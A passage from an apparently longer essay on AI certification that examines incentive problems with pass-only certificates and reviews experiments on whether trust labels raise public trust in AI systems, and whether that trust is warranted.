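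A certificate that only shows whether a system passed gives providers no reward for exceeding the standard. Suppose a provider could spend an extra 10 to turn its good system, worth 100, into an excellent one, worth 120. The improvement is worth twice what it costs. But if both versions carry the same certificate and buyers cannot tell them apart, they sell at the same price, and the provider earns 10 more by supplying the good one. If every provider reasons this way, excellent systems disappear for the same reason that good ones did before.

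Papakonstantinou and colleagues call this the "floor-as-ceiling" problem. They see it in most current AI governance tools, which set a minimum for avoiding harm but do not assess whether a system does any good. The theory gives some reason to expect the same problem with certifiers. In Albano and Lizzeri's *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, producers choose how much quality to supply, and their choice depends strongly on how much information the certifier discloses. In this model, a monopoly certifier gives buyers only a noisy signal.

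In the original example, only bad systems were on sale without certificates, so a minimum standard that brought back the good ones would be a clear improvement. Such a standard does harm only if providers were already exceeding it and cut back once a pass was enough. That could happen if buyers who had relied on detailed evidence or a provider's reputation began to accept the certificate instead.

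Certificates with several grades would give providers a goal above the minimum. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings, and want the higher levels for AI to require evidence of benefits such as better access to a service. Grades help only if the examiner can measure the differences between them, which is much harder for benefits of this kind than for error rates.

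The certifier could print an app's error test results on its certificate. A clinic choosing between two apps that check moles could then see that one made no harmful errors in 30,000 cases and the other made none in 90,000. The clinic would have a reason to pay more for the second app, and its provider would have a reason to pay for the larger test.

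## Whether certificates change public trust

A clinic may compare test results before it buys an app that checks moles, but a patient is more likely to see a certification logo in an app store. Researchers have used experiments and surveys to test whether such labels make the public trust AI more. Most of these studies describe imaginary AI systems, so they can show whether a label raises trust but not whether that trust would be justified.

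### Studies in which labels raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) tested a real label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation, developed it for digital services in general. In 2023 it had 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. A company applies voluntarily, outside auditors check its service against the criteria, and a separate committee reviews their report. The label is valid for three years, with two audits in that time.

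The researchers interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, a sample that matched the Swiss population in age and gender. The survey offered three high-stakes uses of AI (medical diagnosis, loan approval and hiring) and three low-stakes ones (music recommendations, route planning and price comparison). Each participant picked one of each kind and rated both from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same two systems again, assuming both had it.

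| Average rating | Without the label | With the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

These increases are all very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest. Trust ratings for the high-stakes systems had a standard deviation of about 31 points, so the label raised the average by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. People still trusted labeled high-stakes systems less than unlabeled low-stakes ones.

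The study's design probably inflated the increases. Participants gave their second ratings minutes after the first, and in between they answered a question about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. No comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing about a label, which would have shown how much the ratings rise anyway. The foundation behind the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs to the study, though the researchers designed and analysed it independently.

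Comparing separate groups avoids the problem of repeated ratings. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which participants were randomly assigned to see an invented label or not. The experiments measured "cognitive trust", the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and "affective trust", the feeling that it means well, on scales from 1 to 7.

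In the first experiment, 128 people recruited through social media imagined applying for a job at a company that used software called MyJob to choose whom to interview. The label raised their cognitive trust by 0.95 points, their affective trust by 0.84, and their intention to use such systems by 1.1.

The second experiment, with 232 people, compared a simple label with a more detailed one that listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The simple label raised cognitive trust by 2.1 points and the detailed one by 2.6. The third experiment tested the detailed label on 846 people recruited to represent the British population. Cognitive trust was 5.06 with the label and 4.27 without it, a difference of 0.8.

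The same label had less than a third of the effect in the largest and most representative sample. The British figure is the better estimate. An increase of 2.6 on a seven-point scale is hard to believe, and some participants in the second experiment seem to have answered carelessly. Ten of the 232 gave Afghanistan as their country of residence, perhaps because it comes first in an alphabetical list.

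The third experiment also examined how a label affects systems without one. Everyone rated two systems. Among people who had seen a label on one of them, cognitive trust in the unlabelled system averaged 3.92, compared with 4.21 among people who had seen no label. Their intention to use the unlabelled system was also 0.29 points lower. A certificate can thus hurt competitors that simply did not apply for one.

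This effect might be weaker in an ordinary app store. The researchers told participants that the unlabelled system had "not received a certification label", but a provider would have no reason to advertise that.

### Studies in which they made little difference

*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, except that participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal also trusted the AI system more. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a favourable result.

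*Enhancing Perceived Fairness of AI-Based Personnel Selection Procedures* reports a similar result from an experiment with 180 people. Participants were less attracted to an employer that used AI for its selection interviews, and how much a certificate improved their view depended on how trustworthy they considered the label.

Researchers can randomly decide who sees a seal, but not who trusts the organisation behind it, so it is hard to tell whether a respected issuer makes a label effective. People who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general, and so more willing to trust AI as well.

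The most informative negative result comes from an experiment on robo-advisors, which are programs that invest people's money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could give any part of it to an adviser. Chance assigned each of them one of four advisers:

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
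|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-advisor, no information about its quality | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor with a TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Robo-advisor with a formal proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human adviser | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither a TÜV certificate nor a formal proof made people trust the robo-advisor more. The TÜV organisations are household names in Germany because they inspect cars, and the proof was supposed to guarantee that the software took account of the client's goals and attitude to risk. People did feel that they had a clearer idea of how the robo-advisor worked, especially when it came with a proof.

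The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof than with no information. Tausch and colleagues treat this as a hint that quality assurance might affect behaviour even when it doesn't change stated trust, but the hint is very weak. People favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a small shift in answers can move the median a lot. The average investments differed by only about €4,300, with a margin of error of roughly €7,600, and neither of the study's two statistical tests found a significant difference.

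The sample was large enough to detect an effect on trust as large as the one in the British experiment. An increase of 0.8 on a seven-point scale equals about 0.5 on a five-point scale. The robo-advisor figures are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 0.1.

### Labels with several levels

An ordinary certificate shows only that a system passed. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label that graded trustworthiness like a traffic light, with red for low, yellow for intermediate and green for high. The 100 participants, from Germany and Austria, each rated 16 imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some labelled and some not.

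Trust rose steadily from red to green labels, as did acceptance, intention to use the product and the extra amount people said they would pay. Short advertising slogans had no effect on trust. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) had earlier found the same pattern for similar labels that covered only data security and privacy.

The design makes it easy to find an effect, because each participant saw all three colours within a few minutes and little else that distinguished the fridges. A shopper would also consider price and size.

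Products without a label were rated about the same as products with a yellow one. If a traffic-light label were voluntary, a provider whose product earned red would do better to leave it off, since buyers would assume the product was average. A provider whose product earned yellow would gain nothing from showing the label. A graded label can therefore warn people about bad products only if providers have to display it.

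### Why the results differ

The studies used different scales, so the table converts the changes in trust into percentages of the distance from the lowest possible rating to the highest:

| Study | People | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | Same people before and after | +9% |
| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | Same people before and after | +7% |
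| de Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | 128 | Separate groups | +16% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, second experiment, detailed label | 232 | Separate groups | +44% |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 | Separate groups | +13% |
| Tausch and colleagues, certificate | 259 | Separate groups | −3%, not significant |
| Tausch and colleagues, formal proof | 262 | Separate groups | −3%, not significant |

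Repeated ratings by the same people can exaggerate an effect, but they do not explain this pattern, because the largest increases come from separate groups.

A difference in stakes doesn't explain it either. Scharowski and colleagues found that trust rose somewhat more for high-stakes systems, but trust in the low-stakes systems was already fairly high and had less room to rise. Participants had also chosen the scenarios themselves. The British experiment assigned the stakes at random, comparing decisions about jobs and university places with recommendations for music and television series. The label worked about equally well in both.

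Another theory is that labels help only when people already distrust a system. Tausch and colleagues mention research on website seals that found such a "tipping point". But trust without a label was just above the middle of the scale in both the British and the robo-advisor experiments.

A well-known issuer is not enough either. The robo-advisor certificate came from TÜV and had no effect, while the invented label had a large effect despite coming from an unnamed foundation.

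The wording that accompanied the labels is a more promising explanation. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI. Tausch and colleagues told theirs that TÜV had tested the standards and processes of the robo-advisor, FinBot, but added, "However, this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly."

That warning accurately describes most process assessments. If it explains the different results, certificates raise trust mainly when people think they guarantee more than they do. Testing this directly would require showing people the same certificate with and without the warning, which no experiment has done. The two studies also differed in the type of system, the country and the questions about trust.

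All the studies in the table share a weakness: they used imaginary situations, so nobody risked a job application or a real inheritance. Stated trust is somewhat connected to what people do. Participants who trusted the robo-advisor more also gave it more of their imaginary money, but differences in trust accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the sums. A trial in which an app store showed a label to half of its visitors and counted downloads would provide much better evidence.

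### What people say they want

Most people tell researchers that they want independent checks on AI. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label to one without, and 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept its decisions. OwnYourAI, which sells AI consulting, summarises research in which the participants agreed that certification should be mandatory for high-risk systems.

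Asked an open question about who should issue the label, 49% of the Swiss participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. The interviewees wanted auditors with no financial ties to the organisations they assess. Most existing AI certificates meet neither preference, because private companies issue them and the AI providers pay for them.

These answers are weak evidence of what people would do. People give up nothing by preferring a labelled system when the alternative is the same system without a label. The choice is harder if the labelled app costs two euros more per month or makes slightly more mistakes. In the Swiss survey, the label raised people's willingness to use the systems by five to eight points out of 100, far less than one might expect from the 81%.

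Financial advice offers a more direct comparison. Tausch and colleagues cite survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors said certifications or similar credentials were very important when choosing a financial adviser. But in their own experiment, giving people a certified robo-advisor did not increase trust. The surveys and the experiment involved different people, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that certification will raise trust just because people say they value it.

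Among the seals that Wischnewski and colleagues studied, participants understood verification seals the least, yet they most wanted verification for AI systems.

General distrust of AI companies is also a poor measure of demand for certificates. The 2025 Pew survey found such distrust but did not include a question about choosing between a certificate, a new law and avoiding AI altogether.

### Raised trust and warranted trust

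More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. If a certificate persuades patients to rely on a mole app that misses one melanoma in ten, they would have been better off without the certificate. Scharowski, who led the Swiss study, later wrote a dissertation on how to match both trust and distrust in AI to how trustworthy a system is.

People commonly trust AI too little or too much. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and found that people may underuse AI that would help them, for example because they cannot see how it works, but may also rely too much on systems that perform badly. A label that raises trust in every system that carries it reduces underuse but worsens overreliance.

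How much a certificate should raise trust depends on how strict the certifier is. In the earlier example, where 30% of applications were sound, a certificate should raise a patient's confidence in an app to 89% if the certifier passes 5% of the bad ones, but to 45% if it passes half of them. The Swiss participants did not know these pass rates, so nobody can say whether the nine-point increase was too large or too small.

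The same reasoning applies to systems without a certificate. If every provider applied to the strict certifier, only about 2% of the systems left without a certificate would be sound, and patients would be right to avoid them. But if only one provider in ten applied, and good providers were no more likely to apply than bad ones, 28% of the uncertified systems would be sound, almost the same share as before certification. AI certificates are still rare, so the second case is closer to reality. The lower trust in unlabelled systems found in the British experiment would therefore mostly harm providers that had never applied, including good ones.

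A certificate can also lead people to trust qualities that the certifier never examined. The Digital Trust Label's criteria covered matters such as encryption, continuity of service and equal treatment of users. They did not include how often a medical AI gives the right diagnosis, although medical diagnosis was the most popular of the high-stakes scenarios. A company could earn the label by protecting patients' photographs well, even if its model failed to detect their melanomas.

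Some of the Swiss interviewees noticed this problem. One wanted proof that the AI had been right 99% of the time and not just 80%, and others feared that a label without such figures could lead to "blind trust". Only 55% of the survey participants thought the label addressed their concerns about AI. The label's terms also didn't always mean what people expected. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood what "security" covered, but only two had expected what "fair user interaction" turned out to cover.

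Pfeuffer's 2026 experiment is the clearest evidence that a label can raise trust even when it has no connection to quality. A computer assigned the label colours to fridges and voice assistants at random, yet participants' trust still depended on the colours. This was reasonable, since they had learned that green meant high trustworthiness and had almost nothing else to go on. Participants who rated their own AI skills more highly reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less.

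### Telling a strict certificate from an empty one

The experiments give little reason to expect that people will limit the harm of empty certificates by recognising and ignoring them. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, the detailed label raised cognitive trust by about half a point more than the simple one. The detailed label listed principles such as fairness and transparency, which any certifier can do, but gave no additional evidence that the system followed them.

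People may not know which labels exist. Amtivo's *Britain's Trust Problem* describes a British survey that mixed ten real trust marks with three invented ones, including one from a fictitious "Residential Electrical Safety Authority". According to Amtivo, the invented marks fooled one person in three. Amtivo is a certification company and benefits if people worry about fake marks, and the survey was not about AI. But AI labels are newer than most of the real marks in the survey, so people have had less time to learn them.

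The issuer's reputation is a more useful clue, and Wischnewski and colleagues found that people who trusted the issuer responded to its seal. But an issuer can keep a good reputation after its work becomes careless. TRUSTe's seal appeared on well-known websites for years while the company was also certifying many bad ones, and TÜV Rheinland's reputation did not protect the women who received PIP's breast implants.

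Experience with a system can also correct the trust that a misleading certificate creates. The study that comes closest to testing this gave 644 people an AI system to help identify bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research, reports that people initially trusted certified systems more than uncertified ones (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant with them. After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most to their trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. People were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment further reduced their trust.

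The certificate also made people who used an unreliable system more likely to follow its correct advice. Sensible reliance requires rejecting wrong advice too, though, and someone who simply follows a certified system more often will accept more of its wrong advice as well.

The participants could revise their opinion because they saw the system in use. Patients and loan applicants seldom see the systems that affect them in use, so the people who most need a certificate would be the last to find out that it was unwarranted.

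Even when people see results, they can draw the wrong conclusion. At the end of the robo-advisor experiment, Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that their adviser had earned 10% a year over five years and the other half that it had lost 3% a year, naming market conditions as one of the reasons in both cases. Participants told of a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, while those told of a loss rated it at 3.4. A single result that depended partly on luck affected participants far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof did.

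Telling people how accurate an AI is can help them when its advice is poor. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked participants to read game show transcripts and judge who was lying, with advice from an AI. When the AI was poor and participants hadn't been told, they did worse than they would have alone. Their performance recovered once the researchers disclosed how well the AI actually performed. A good AI helped them with or without the disclosure.

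This supports printing test results on certificates, as long as the results are true. The participants could believe the figures because the researchers had measured the AI's performance. A patient who reads an error rate on a mole app's certificate has to trust that the certifier measured it properly, and would probably be just as convinced by a number the certifier had copied from the provider.
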